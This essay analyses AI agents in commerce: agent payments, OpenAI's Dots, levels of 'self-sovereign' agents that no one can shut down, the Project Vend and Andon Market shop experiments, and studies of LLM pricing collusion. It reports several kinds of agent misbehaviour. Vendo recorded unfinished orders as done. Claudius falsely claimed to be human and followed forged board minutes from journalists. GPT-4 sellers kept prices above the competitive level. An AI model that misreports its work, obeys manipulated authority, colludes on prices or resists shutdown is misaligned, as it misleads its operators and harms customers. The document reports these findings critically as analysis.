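AP2's mandates would be cumbersome for a payment of a tenth of a cent. The web has had a status code for small payments, 402 "Payment Required", since its early years, but hardly anyone used it. Allen and colleagues say this is because people found it tiring to judge whether each page was worth a few cents. An agent can make such decisions very quickly, within a policy that its user sets once.

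The x402 protocol revives the old code. A website answers an agent's request with the code and a price. The agent's software pays, usually in stablecoins, and the website then provides what the agent asked for. The bicycle agent might pay two cents this way to look up a serial number in a register of stolen bicycles.

Fees are the main argument for a separate system. Xu gives $0.001 as a possible price for one use of a model and $0.30 as a typical minimum fee for a card payment. At those prices, a thousand uses would cost $1, and paying for each by card would add $300 in fees. The agent's owner could avoid most of this by buying a month of access at a time, as businesses do now, but only from suppliers chosen beforehand. With x402, an agent can pay a supplier its owner hadn't chosen. Allen and colleagues think that supporters of cryptocurrency still have to show, with figures, that it serves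 agents better than conventional payment systems.

### OpenAI's Dots

Millions of people are more likely to encounter delegated payment in a consumer product than in a protocol. OpenAI launched Dots, its personal agents, on 29 September 2026. Its announcement, *Introducing dots*, describes them as "always-on agents". According to the Japanese version, *dots のご紹介* (2026), each one runs on the GPT-6 Astra model, has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps.

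The user chooses which apps to connect, gives the Dot its goals and defines what it may do alone, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). A Dot can also find work for itself. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot that nobody asked to watch prices notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request in the user's name.

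Since 2 December, Dots have also been able to sign in to websites with the user's saved passwords. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that the user approves the login, after which the Dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. One approval can therefore cover many actions on the same site, so counting approvals would overstate how closely the user supervises the Dot after login.

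Payments are controlled more strictly, because each purchase through ChatGPT Wallet still needs its own security check. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* that OpenAI is working with four fraud-detection companies to help shops recognise legitimate purchases by agents.

The user supplies a Dot's identity, accounts and money, while OpenAI supplies the model, the computer and the wallet. Either can stop it from shopping. A Dot may work all night without a person, and OpenAI plans to let users approve whole categories of purchases in advance, but the Dot would still have nothing to run on if OpenAI closed the account.

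### Self-sovereign agents

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define an agent for which this dependence would largely disappear. It is a long-lasting AI system that obtains and manages whatever it needs to keep itself running, and that plans and acts online with no need for people to keep taking part. It has four properties:

- **Operational independence:** it performs tasks without people overseeing it in real time.
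- **Resource autonomy:** it obtains, manages and spends enough to keep running without a fixed human sponsor.
- **Persistence:** no single party can easily shut it down.
- **Adaptive capability:** it changes its behaviour, strategies or tools as conditions change.

The bicycle agent has the first property and perhaps a little of the fourth. Its owner could shut down the business from a phone, however impressive the agent's log and profits may look.

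Qu and colleagues arrange these properties into four levels. At Level 1, an agent can carry out long tasks with tools, but a sponsor supplies its accounts, computing and means of payment. Dots and the Project Deal agents are at this level. At Level 2, the agent controls its own funds, buys the services it needs and earns enough to cover its costs. Whoever controls its computer can still stop it, however much money it has.

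An agent reaches Level 3 when its copies start up faster than anyone can shut them down. A Level 4 agent can also revise its own strategies, tools and code well enough to keep operating as markets and rules change.

A Level 4 agent could run for years without approval, monitoring or a sponsor, but it would still pursue a goal that someone chose during setup. Qu and colleagues consider only agents that pursue objectives set by their developers, such as steady revenue, without rewriting them.

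The levels are also based on agents gaining the four properties in a set order, though agents need not gain them that way. An agent that adapted very well would still be at Level 1 if its owner paid every bill. An evaluator can learn more from the four properties than from the level.

### The break-even condition

An agent that has to pay its own way must earn at least what it costs to run. Qu and colleagues write this as

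E[R] ≥ C_op, where C_op = C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry.

R is the agent's revenue over a chosen period, such as a week, and E[R] is its expected value, the average over many such periods. C_op is the total operating cost over the same period. The table divides C_op into its five parts, with invented figures for the bicycle agent that total $700.

| Cost | What it covers | Bicycle agent, per week |
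|---|---|---|
| C_inf | Running the model | $300 |
| C_tool | Outside tools and paid services | $120 |
| C_cloud | Servers and storage | $60 |
| C_tx | Fees for making payments | $120 |
| C_retry | Failed attempts and repeats | $100 |

The formula has no term for the cost of stock, so it suits an agent that sells digital work better than one that sells goods. If the bicycle agent sells 100 bicycles at $150 each, its sales are $15,000. Comparing sales with $700 would make almost any trader look self-sustaining, so R should be the weekly margin of $1,200. That leaves the agent with $500, and it passes the test.

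Now suppose the couriers refuse to deliver outside the city, so the owner spends 20 hours a week driving bicycles to buyers there. At $30 an hour, this work is worth $600, and counting it turns the $500 surplus into a $100 loss. The agent appears to support itself only because the five costs leave out the owner's unpaid work.

The $500 weekly surplus would pay for 16 hours and 40 minutes of human help at $30 an hour. At $20 an hour it would pay for 25 hours, and the same agent would have $100 left after paying for all 20 hours of help. Because the wage affects whether the agent can pay for its help, an evaluator should report the hours as well as the money. The total should include the time the owner spends reading logs and deciding refunds. It should also include the help people have given when companies let agents run whole shops.

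Breaking even on average doesn't guarantee that an agent stays solvent either. Suppose the bicycle agent's margin is equally likely to be $2,400 or nothing each week, which still averages $1,200. It starts with $1,000 and pays $700 a week. Two bad weeks would cost it $1,400, so it has a one in four chance of running out of money in its first two weeks, even though it meets the break-even condition throughout. Qu and colleagues recognise that an agent would need reserves. Whoever provides them is a sponsor for as long as the agent might need them.

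Real figures on what agents earn and spend are scarce. One developer reported on LinkedIn that his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in roughly a week. Qu and colleagues also cite a model that its maker says can cost about $1 an hour to run. Running such a model nonstop for a week would cost $168, leaving $32 of the $200 for tools, hosting and other expenses. The two figures come from different systems, so the calculation shows only how thin the margin could be. Qu and colleagues note that the field lacks comprehensive benchmarks that measure an agent's revenue and costs together.

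### Why no full example exists yet

In April 2026, Qu and colleagues wrote that no fully self-sovereign agents existed yet, but argued that they were possible in the near term. They gave several reasons why none existed: small errors accumulate over long tasks, agents that modify themselves can get worse at things they used to do well, and there was little evidence that agents could support themselves for long in realistic conditions. They cited the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects, in which leading agents completed about 2.5% of projects to a professional standard. That result dates from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so it is weak evidence about what agents could earn today.

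Qu and colleagues also answer five objections. Perhaps the most natural is that developers have little reason to build an agent they can't control. Qu and colleagues reply that account suspensions and policy changes cost developers money, so an agent that depends less on any one platform might earn more, and that some people would release an uncontrolled agent as an experiment. The reply about profit is only partly convincing, because a developer who wants the profits needs some way to collect them. Qu and colleagues expect the first arrangements to be ones that pay the developer. In one, the developer and the agent share a wallet, which the developer could empty.

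They answer the objection that agents can't earn enough by arguing that an agent doesn't have to be good at everything or profitable all the time. It could survive on one narrow kind of work, and falling computing costs will widen the range of work it can choose from. This is reasonable, though a narrow business is also easier to lose. They note that most existing agents with their own wallets depend on a single source of income, typically meme coins (cryptocurrencies based on jokes), and that a change in one platform's policy could end it.

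Two more objections are that cloud companies, platforms and governments will block self-sovereign agents, and that legal liability will deter people from launching them. Qu and colleagues reply that these pressures would make such agents rarer but not impossible, since liability works best against an owner whom a court can identify. Rarity may matter more for a market agent than they allow. The bicycle agent needs a marketplace full of ordinary buyers, and that marketplace can exclude it even if such agents exist elsewhere.

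Finally, even a few rare agents could do lasting harm, as early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) did after starting on the fringes. But that risk is separate from how autonomous today's market agents are, and almost all of them have a sponsor who could stop paying.

### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal is the best-known possible exception. Qu and colleagues describe it as an autonomous chatbot that managed a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and they count it as a partial form of self-sovereign agent. They cite an October 2025 BBC article whose headline begins "An AI became a crypto millionaire".

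The chatbot could not legally have been a millionaire. Qu and colleagues explain that legal systems don't recognise AI software as an independent legal actor, and that courts look to the developers, deployers or operators instead. Whatever was in the wallet belonged to a person or an organisation, however freely the chatbot could spend it.

It is harder to tell how freely Truth Terminal could spend, because "managed" covers several arrangements. A chatbot might publish its own posts or write them for its creator to publish. It might have its own key for signing payments or only propose payments for its creator to sign. Qu and colleagues don't specify who held Truth Terminal's keys, who could log in to its social media account or who paid for its model and server, so their description doesn't establish how much its creator controlled.

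Truth Terminal's level depends on those details. If the creator held the only key, it was at Level 1, with the creator as a sponsor who held a lot of money. If the chatbot had a key too, it could spend without permission, but the creator could still have emptied the wallet. It would have reached Level 2 only if it could also buy its own computing and earned enough to pay for it. In any of these cases, the social media company could have closed the account and cut the chatbot off from its audience.

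A month-long trial could distinguish between these possibilities for any similar agent. The creator would stop signing payments, approving posts and paying bills, and an observer would record which bills the agent paid, from which account, and what stopped working first.

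## Human help in shops and trading accounts run by agents

Several companies have given an agent real money and let it trade or run a shop for weeks or months. The agents made many decisions alone, but people stocked shelves, changed the software and stopped bad deals. Only some of this help is compatible with calling the agents autonomous.

Deliveries and repairs are bought services, which every shop owner pays for. The owner decides what the shop needs and someone else does it. An agent that orders a delivery is running its shop as much as a human owner who orders one. But human help is substituted judgement when someone makes a decision that the agent should have made, such as when an employee sees that the agent is about to sign an illegal contract and tells it to stop.

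A simple way to tell the two kinds of help apart is to ask whether the shop's decisions would change with a different helper. Replacing one competent courier with another would not change them, but the shop would have signed the illegal contract if the employee who spotted it had been on holiday.

### Anthropic's office shop

In spring 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic ran the experiment, called Project Vend, with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments. The agent, which the staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. According to Willison's *Project Vend*, its prompt included an instruction to make a profit and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

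The first phase lasted about a month, according to The Decoder, and the shop lost money. Anthropic reports that a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. After one of them questioned the discount, it announced that it would end discount codes, but it started offering them again within days. For a while it also claimed to be a person and said it would deliver orders in a blue blazer.

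Andon Labs' employees restocked the shop as a paid service. The company also played the wholesaler without Claudius knowing, and the agent's email tool couldn't send real emails. Claudius could find suppliers online but never had to deal with a real one, so the experiment didn't test a large part of a shopkeeper's job.

The second phase went much better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an upgrade to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and the addition of software for tracking customers, a web browser and a display of what each item had cost. New instructions that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them were among the most useful changes. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare.

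Anthropic also added two agents. One designed custom merchandise, some of which made a decent profit. The other, Seymour Cash, acted as Claudius's chief executive. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Seymour Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses, including a habit of chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable in spite of Seymour Cash.

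Seymour Cash's decisions don't count as human help, because no person made them. But people saw that Claudius was giving too much away, decided that it needed a supervisor and built one. People also made several decisions directly:

- Claudius had no way to pay suppliers, so a person checked every purchase.
- Both agents were ready to agree on a price in advance for 400 pounds of onions, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.
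- Claudius offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone.
- A customer convinced Claudius that a man called Mihir had won an election for chief executive, and the project's staff had to take control back.

Anthropic acknowledges that the agents needed "a great deal of human support", both for physical work and for getting out of situations like these. The profits in the second phase therefore came from the work of both the agents and the people who helped them. The onion contract was worth only $260, so it wouldn't have bankrupted the shop, but the seriousness of an illegal contract depends on more than the amount of money involved.

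### The newsroom shop

Customers tried harder to exploit Claudius, the agent in a shop in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Anthropic and Andon Labs set up the shop in November 2025 and ran it for three weeks. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* reports that Claudius started with $1,000 and could make purchases of up to $80 each on its own.

Joanna Stern, the reporter who looked after the shop, wrote an account that To Vima republished. Claudius ran on Sonnet 3.7 at first and kept to its rules while only a few people could message it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. One of them sent and received more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine, and Claudius declared a day of free goods. Another cited a made-up company rule and told Claudius to stop charging, so it cut every price to zero. It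 also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, all of which it gave away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

A PlayStation 5 costs several times the $80 limit, so either someone approved the purchase or the limit didn't work. If someone approved it, that person shares the blame for the shop's most famous mistake.

After a week, Anthropic switched to a version with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. The new version ended the giveaway and refused price cuts for a while. Then the journalist who had invented the Soviet story produced a forged company document and fake board minutes, which suspended Seymour Cash's powers and all sales for profit. The two agents discussed and accepted the documents, and everything became free again. Andon Labs eventually ended the experiment.

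Stern received the goods, shelved them and, because the shop had no sensors, recorded the stock. Someone also returned the PlayStation. Apart from the replacement after the first week, people seem to have done almost nothing to correct Claudius's judgement from day to day. The newsroom is therefore a better test of how long the agent could manage alone. The first version lasted a few days with hostile customers.

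The shop in Anthropic's own offices also used Sonnet 4.5 and the same artificial chief executive, but it made money. The customers probably explain much of the difference between the two shops. The journalists had just started pressing Claudius for discounts, which Anthropic's employees had grown tired of doing. Anthropic and Andon Labs also suggested that the newsroom agent had too many messages to keep track of. An agent whose profit depends on customers losing interest in cheating it has limited independence, even if nobody supervises it.

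### Andon Labs' own shop and café

On 1 April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market in San Francisco with an agent called Luna in charge. Andon Labs gave Luna a $100,000 budget and a company credit card, and told it to make a profit. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and that it designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. Luna had far more freedom than Claudius to choose what kind of business to run.

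The shop lost about $13,000 early on, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, which gives the rent as $7,500 a month. By September the $100,000 was down to $60,000, according to an SFGATE report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The same report says revenue was far below the cost of running the model. The shop would therefore fail the break-even condition even without counting rent or wages.

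The $40,000 decline is hard to interpret without knowing who pays the rent, which comes to $37,500 over five months. If Luna's budget covers it, rent accounts for nearly all of the decline. If Andon Labs pays it separately, the real loss is about $77,500. The three-year lease commits Andon Labs to $270,000, much more than Luna ever had. A human owner with $100,000 might not have got that lease without a guarantor.

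A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026), published in December, shows the shop's tablet displaying the name Claude Fable 5.2 and the figure $26,247.21. The figure could be the remaining budget or something else, such as total sales. The model's name shows that someone replaced the model that made the shop's decisions at some point after August, so "Luna" has been at least two different agents.

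Some of Luna's errors only cost money. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. It lost the staff schedule the day after opening and had to email everyone to ask who could come in. Two doctors who visited in June found Luna offline, and the clerk was not authorized to take payment. They spent about two weeks exchanging emails to buy two mugs, which arrived broken.

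The clearest case of people substituting their judgement for the agent's involved an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier, then lost track of it. Luna gave warnings and arranged training but took no further action. Andon Labs' staff told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out.

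Luna wrote the policy and made the recommendation, but people noticed that the policy wasn't working, chose when to raise it, and made the final decision. Andon Labs acknowledged in a blog post, quoted by Goryachev, that "we had to remind her to act". Its co-founder Lukas Petersson said a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner. News reports nevertheless described the dismissal as the first time an AI had fired a person.

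Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm under an agent called Mona. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, and the staff had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

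### Where bought services become substituted judgement

Whether help is physical or mental doesn't determine whether it counts against an agent, since owners regularly buy judgement from lawyers, accountants and designers. If Claudius had asked a lawyer about the onion contract and paid for the advice, it would have handled the problem as a sensible owner does. Its failure to see any need to ask counted against it.

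Two questions settle most cases. Did the agent recognise that it needed help, and was it free to ignore the answer? A lawyer's advice passes both tests. An employee's unrequested warning about onions fails the first. A required check on every purchase fails the second, since the agent can't buy anything if the checker refuses. (If the checker never refuses, the check has little effect on the business, but the agent's operator would still need to show that from the records.)

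The same questions help with the bicycle agent's couriers. If the agent tells couriers to refuse cracked frames, a courier who refuses one is doing an inspection the agent paid for. But a courier who refuses a bicycle because it looks stolen, when nobody asked for that check, is using their own judgement.

| What people did | Example | How to classify it |
|---|---|---|
| Stocked shelves | Andon Labs at Anthropic's office; Stern in the newsroom | Bought service |
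| Recorded the stock | Stern | Bought service, if the person only reports what is there |
| Supplied accounts, premises and permits | Andon Labs at Andon Market | Infrastructure control |
| Checked purchases | Every purchase in Project Vend's second phase | Approval, and substituted judgement whenever the answer is no |
| Changed the prompt, tools or model | All the shops with a later version | Setup for the period that follows |
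| Added a supervising agent | Seymour Cash | Setup; the supervisor's own decisions are not human |
| Stopped a bad deal | The onion contract | Substituted judgement |
| Reminded the agent of its own rules | Luna's attendance policy | Substituted judgement |
| Ended the experiment | Andon Labs in the newsroom | Infrastructure control |

Changes to the software are the hardest kind of human help to classify. Writing a better prompt before a run is ordinary setup, but rewriting it during the run because of something the agent did is a correction, even if nobody touches the individual deals. Anthropic kept changing Project Vend's design throughout the second phase, so the rise in profits on its graph partly reflects people learning how to run a shop through an agent.

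One solution is to start a new trial whenever a person changes the prompt, tools or model. The newsroom shop's run then counts as two trials, of one week and two weeks. Andon Market's eight months become at least two shorter trials, and perhaps many more. This rule is strict, since even a minor repair to a payment tool would start a new trial. An evaluator could exempt repairs that restore how something worked before, because making such a repair isn't running the shop.

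Employees also make it harder to tell how much of a shop an agent runs itself. Felix, a clerk at Andon Market, told IEEE Spectrum that "it's almost like I'm running the store", according to Slashdot. When Luna, the shop's agent, tells him to check something in the back room, he sometimes ignores the instruction because he doesn't want to leave the shop unattended. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in the floor for a coaster and asked him to pick it up. Another worker told Pirate Wires that his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity".

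Human managers also rely on clerks who know when to ignore them, so Felix's common sense doesn't by itself show that Luna isn't in charge. The problem is one of degree. If a manager stayed away for a week, a shop with good staff would carry on almost as normal. An evaluator could test the agent's contribution in the same way, by switching Luna off for a week and comparing sales. If they hardly changed, the clerks had been doing most of the work that mattered. (The clerks would need permission to take payments during the test, which they lacked when the two doctors visited.)

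Human managers get reminders from their bosses too, so a defender of these agents might object that the standard is too strict. A shop manager who needed one reminder a year would still be running the shop. Whether the same is true of an agent depends on how often it needs reminders, and the operators don't report that.

### A trading account that the harness calls on a schedule

Trading accounts avoid many of these difficulties because they need no shelves, couriers or clerks. The best-known public trial is Alpha Arena, a contest run by the AI trading company Nof1. In its first season, from mid-October to early November 2025, six models each traded $10,000 of real money in cryptocurrency futures, which are contracts that let a trader bet on a coin's price with borrowed money.

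Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek's model about 5%. The other four, made by Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI, lost between about 30% and 63%, with OpenAI's GPT-5 losing the most. Some of the losing models traded so often that fees used up a good part of their money. These results can't be used to rank the models by skill, because the season was short, each model had only one account, and borrowed money magnifies luck as much as judgement.

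Every two to three minutes, Nof1's harness sent each model the current prices and the state of its account, and the model replied with an instruction to buy, sell, hold or close a position. Over 17 days, that made about 8,000 to 12,000 calls per model. No person approved the trades, and nobody rescued a losing account, since that would have spoiled the contest. GPT-5's final balance of less than $4,000 is therefore a much clearer measure of its own decisions, within the setup it had, than Project Vend's profits are of Claudius's.

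In that setup, however, Nof1 chose the coins, the data, the format of the answers and when the models could act. A shop agent has to work out what business to be in, which messages matter and when to raise a subject that nobody has mentioned. Luna failed at this when it lost track of its attendance policy. A model in Alpha Arena couldn't fail in this way, because the harness showed it the account every few minutes.

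| Human contribution | Shop that deals with customers for weeks | Trading account called on a schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing products and prices | Mostly removed | People choose what the agent can trade; the agent chooses trades |
| Deciding when to act | Partly removed; customers' messages prompt much of the work | Kept, in the form of the schedule |
| Approving each transaction | Removed for sales, often kept for purchases | Removed |
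| Physical work | Kept | Removed |
| Rescuing the agent | Kept, an unknown number of times | Removed during the contest |
| Supplying money and accounts | Kept | Kept |

So the shop removes more of the planning that people normally do in advance, and the trading account removes more of the help that people give along the way. A result from one can't substitute for a result from the other. An agent that trades alone for 17 days has shown that it can do a narrow job without approval or rescue, but not that it could cope with a customer who brings forged minutes of a board meeting. The models in Alpha Arena had no customers who could argue with them, and that may have protected them more than any skill they had.

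### What the operators leave out

None of the operators' accounts of these shops gives total staff hours or the number of interventions. Anthropic's "great deal of human support" could mean an hour a week or a full-time job. The omission is serious because Anthropic said it ran Project Vend to find out whether models can work for days or weeks without human intervention.

The hours would also show whether the shops could pay for their help. On one day in the second phase, Seymour Cash congratulated Claudius on sales of $408.75. At the 50% margin Seymour Cash demanded, that would leave about $204, enough for less than seven hours of help at $30 an hour, including all the restocking, purchase checks and rescues. This was a good day, with sales at about twice the target.

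Luna's own account is no more precise. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, says that it makes dozens of decisions a day and that most happen without human input. If it makes 30 a day, "most" would be true whether people contributed to 49% of them (about 15 a day) or 1% (about two a week). The post gives useful examples, including orders for tinned seafood that no person approved and a broken checkout tool that Luna reported to "the Board". But a language model wrote it 13 days after the shop opened, and agents of this kind have invented meetings and payments, so Andon Labs' logs would be much better evidence.

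The interventions that operators describe are also a biased sample, because onion contracts and blue blazers make better stories than a staff member fixing a wrong delivery address. The published cases therefore show what kinds of help the agents needed, but counting them would probably greatly underestimate how often people stepped in.

Agents' own records can't fill the gap either. Andon Labs had an agent called Vendo buy supplies for a Fortune conference, and about 25 journalists sent it requests. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded items as obtained when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before, and the goods only just arrived in time. An evaluator who relied on Vendo's notes would have counted those orders as finished.

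Andon Labs publicly claims more autonomy for its agents than the evidence supports. Its Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, describes "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". Lichtenberg reports that Petersson told an editor on stage at the Fortune conference that agents were running real businesses without a single human decision-maker. According to Moneywise, Petersson also said that Luna has "full autonomy" apart from the lease, but Moneywise adds that Andon Labs' team still approves significant purchases. These two statements can't both be accurate. The Next Web overstates the human role when it says that every decision of consequence followed a human prompt, since Luna chose the shop's stock and staff.

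Petersson's claim is more plausible for vending machines. He said at the conference that, a year after the first one opened, he didn't think people could do much better. When an audience member asked about more complicated settings, he acknowledged that agents do better in simpler businesses. His impression fits the improvement in Project Vend, but an average profit per machine and a count of rescues would be more convincing.

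The evidence supports a description of Andon Market that is narrower than "ran a shop" and much more useful to a potential user. For eight months, agents called Luna have chosen most of the stock, prices and working hours, which is impressive even with human help. Over the same period, Andon Labs has held the lease, employed the staff, approved large purchases, changed the model at least once and corrected Luna's judgement an unknown number of times.

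In September 2026, Andon Labs announced Pion, a version of its own platform that lets other people hand over a business to agents, and opened a waiting list. Anyone who uses it will have to provide the human help that Andon Labs has been providing, and will want to know how many hours a week to set aside.

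## Whether market behaviour comes from the agents or their designers

Nobody approved trades or rescued an account while the Alpha Arena contest ran, but that doesn't show who decided how the models would trade. Suppose the bicycle agent runs without intervention for a month and raises its prices every week. It may have worked out that buyers would pay more, or its owner may have written "raise prices weekly" in its instructions. The record of approvals and interventions would be the same in both cases.

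### The locus of decision

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents are autonomous when they are "the primary locus of decision-making", even if a user gives them a high-level goal. Lee and colleagues contrast such agents with the trading programs on financial exchanges, which compete for profit in large numbers and under strict rules, but each carry out a strategy that their firm wrote beforehand. They describe these programs as a society of firms, because any pattern in the trading follows from what people at the firms chose.

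Autonomy is one of four properties that they require of a society of agents:

- **Individualised objectives:** each agent pursues its own interests or its user's, even when these conflict with other agents' interests. A planner, a coder and a reviewer that build one program together don't qualify.
- **Rules and governance:** a shared platform determines what agents may do, what they can see and what happens if they break the rules.
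- **Autonomy:** the agents reason and act independently.
- **Scale and complexity:** many agents interact over a long period. Two or three agents haggling are too few, and a chatbot with a billion users doesn't qualify either, because its conversations don't affect one another.

Lee and colleagues judge that no system yet has all four. Economic simulations usually have conflicting objectives but few agents and fixed procedures. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has many agents, but its public posts don't show whether an agent or its user's prompting produced them. Project Deal, which they don't discuss, seems to have had the first three properties during trading, but it was a small society of 69 agents that traded for a week.

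The criterion is hard to apply because the word "primary" requires comparing the agent's contribution with people's contributions, and Lee and colleagues don't provide a way to do that. They suggest expressing autonomy as a number, such as the size of the set of actions an agent may take. That would measure how much freedom an agent has, but not where its strategy came from. Pricing experiments offer better evidence of where a strategy came from, because the researchers know every choice that people made.

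### Programs that learned to keep prices high

The best-known experiment is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two simulated sellers repeatedly set prices at the same time and see the results. Each unit costs 1 to make. If the sellers met only once, each would do best to charge the competitive price of about 1.47 when the other did the same. A monopolist that owned both businesses would charge about 1.92.

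A program sets the price for each seller by Q-learning, a form of trial and error. It keeps a score, Q(s, a), for charging price a in situation s, where the situation is the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 permitted prices there are 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 scores. After each round the program updates the score it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × best score in the next situation]

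Here α is the speed of learning and δ, normally 0.95, is the weight on future profit. The program chooses prices at random at first, then increasingly chooses the price with the highest score. It starts with no information about the market and can communicate with the other program only through prices.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and measured the sellers' gain as

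Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

A Δ of 0 means full competition, and a Δ of 1 means the sellers earned as much as a monopolist would. The average Δ was between 0.7 and 0.9 across the learning settings that Calvano and colleagues tried. The programs also learned to sustain high prices. If one cut its price, the other did too, and after a limited price war both gradually raised their prices again. Two programs might also charge too much because they failed to find the best price, so economists generally reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that depend on the threat of retaliation.

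Nobody had specified this strategy, but it depended heavily on settings that people had chosen. When Calvano and colleagues lowered δ to 0.35, so that the programs cared much less about future profit, the gain fell from over 80% to 16%, and up to 12 of those 16 points could come from the limited choice of prices. Programs that couldn't remember the previous round also gained little. A programmer who sets the memory and δ may therefore be deciding whether two sellers collude, probably without realising it.

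The programs also learned very slowly. With mid-range settings, their behaviour took an average of 850,000 rounds to stabilise. At one price change a day, that is more than 2,300 years, although prices began to rise much earlier. A shop would therefore have to train such a program in a simulated market before using it, and a person would have to design the simulation.

### One sentence in a prompt

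Language models don't need this training, because their developers have already trained them on large amounts of text. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put OpenAI's GPT-4 in charge of each seller in a market. Every round, the model received its costs, the results of up to 100 earlier rounds and the notes it had written for itself. The prompt made long-run profit the top priority, but didn't mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was also software.

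Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the prompt, with 21 runs of 300 rounds for each. In both, they told the agent to explore many pricing strategies. In the first, they added that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability". In the second, they invited risky or aggressive experiments and noted that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level over the last 50 rounds. The average was 1.69 with the second prompt and much higher with the first, which sometimes pushed prices above the monopoly level. Agents with the first prompt consistently said yes when Fish and colleagues asked them whether undercutting would sell more. The second prompt therefore changed the agents' prices without telling them anything new about demand.

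Agents with the first prompt also wrote more often in their notes about avoiding price wars. To check whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to an early round and replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence. A sentence about avoiding a price war raised the next price by 0.039 on average, and one about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Each effect is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, so the notes explain only part of what the agents did.

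In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the test of the first prompt with GPT-5.2, a model two years newer. Prices averaged 1.79, and the sellers' profit was about 43% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. That is well below the figures for Q-learning but still far above the competitive level.

### Changing the model and the market

Other researchers have since changed the model or the market and found different price levels. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The first prompt again led to higher prices than the second, with 76% of its runs ending above the competitive price, compared with 29% for the second. But the second prompt's average price was below the competitive price, so the claim that both prompts produce high prices did not hold with this model.

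Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models in a similar market. All three proprietary models kept profits above the competitive level, even with a third seller.

Adding sellers eventually makes high prices hard to sustain. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) told DeepSeek-R1 agents to value long-run profit. Prices were 22% above the competitive level with two sellers and 36% above it with three, but only 11% with four and 3% with five. A result from two sellers is therefore a poor guide to prices in an online marketplace with hundreds of sellers.

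Garra also tested ways to lower prices, using seven runs for each prompt and treatment. The table shows the average price with the first prompt.

| What Garra changed | Average price |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.73 |
| Added a warning that the market was monitored | 1.58 |
| Deducted a penalty from profit when prices stayed high | 1.51 |
| Added a third seller with random prices around 1.47 | 1.33 |

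The agents weren't told how the penalty worked, and Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they had noticed it. They saw lower profits and adjusted. A person who read only their reasoning could conclude that they had decided to charge less, when the cause was a rule someone had added to the market.

### Three tests of who decided

In all these experiments, nobody told the agents to keep prices high, but people's choices strongly influenced whether the agents did so. To judge whether a strategy came from the agent or its designer, an evaluator could try asking whether anyone specified it, whether the designer could predict it, and whether it changes when the prompt changes. The table applies these tests to a simple script and to the two kinds of pricing agent.

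| System | Did anyone specify the strategy? | Could the designer predict it? | Does it change with the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script that cuts prices by 5% every Monday | Yes | Yes | It has no prompt |
| Q-learning programs | No | Roughly, since 2020 | They have no prompt, but memory and δ matter |
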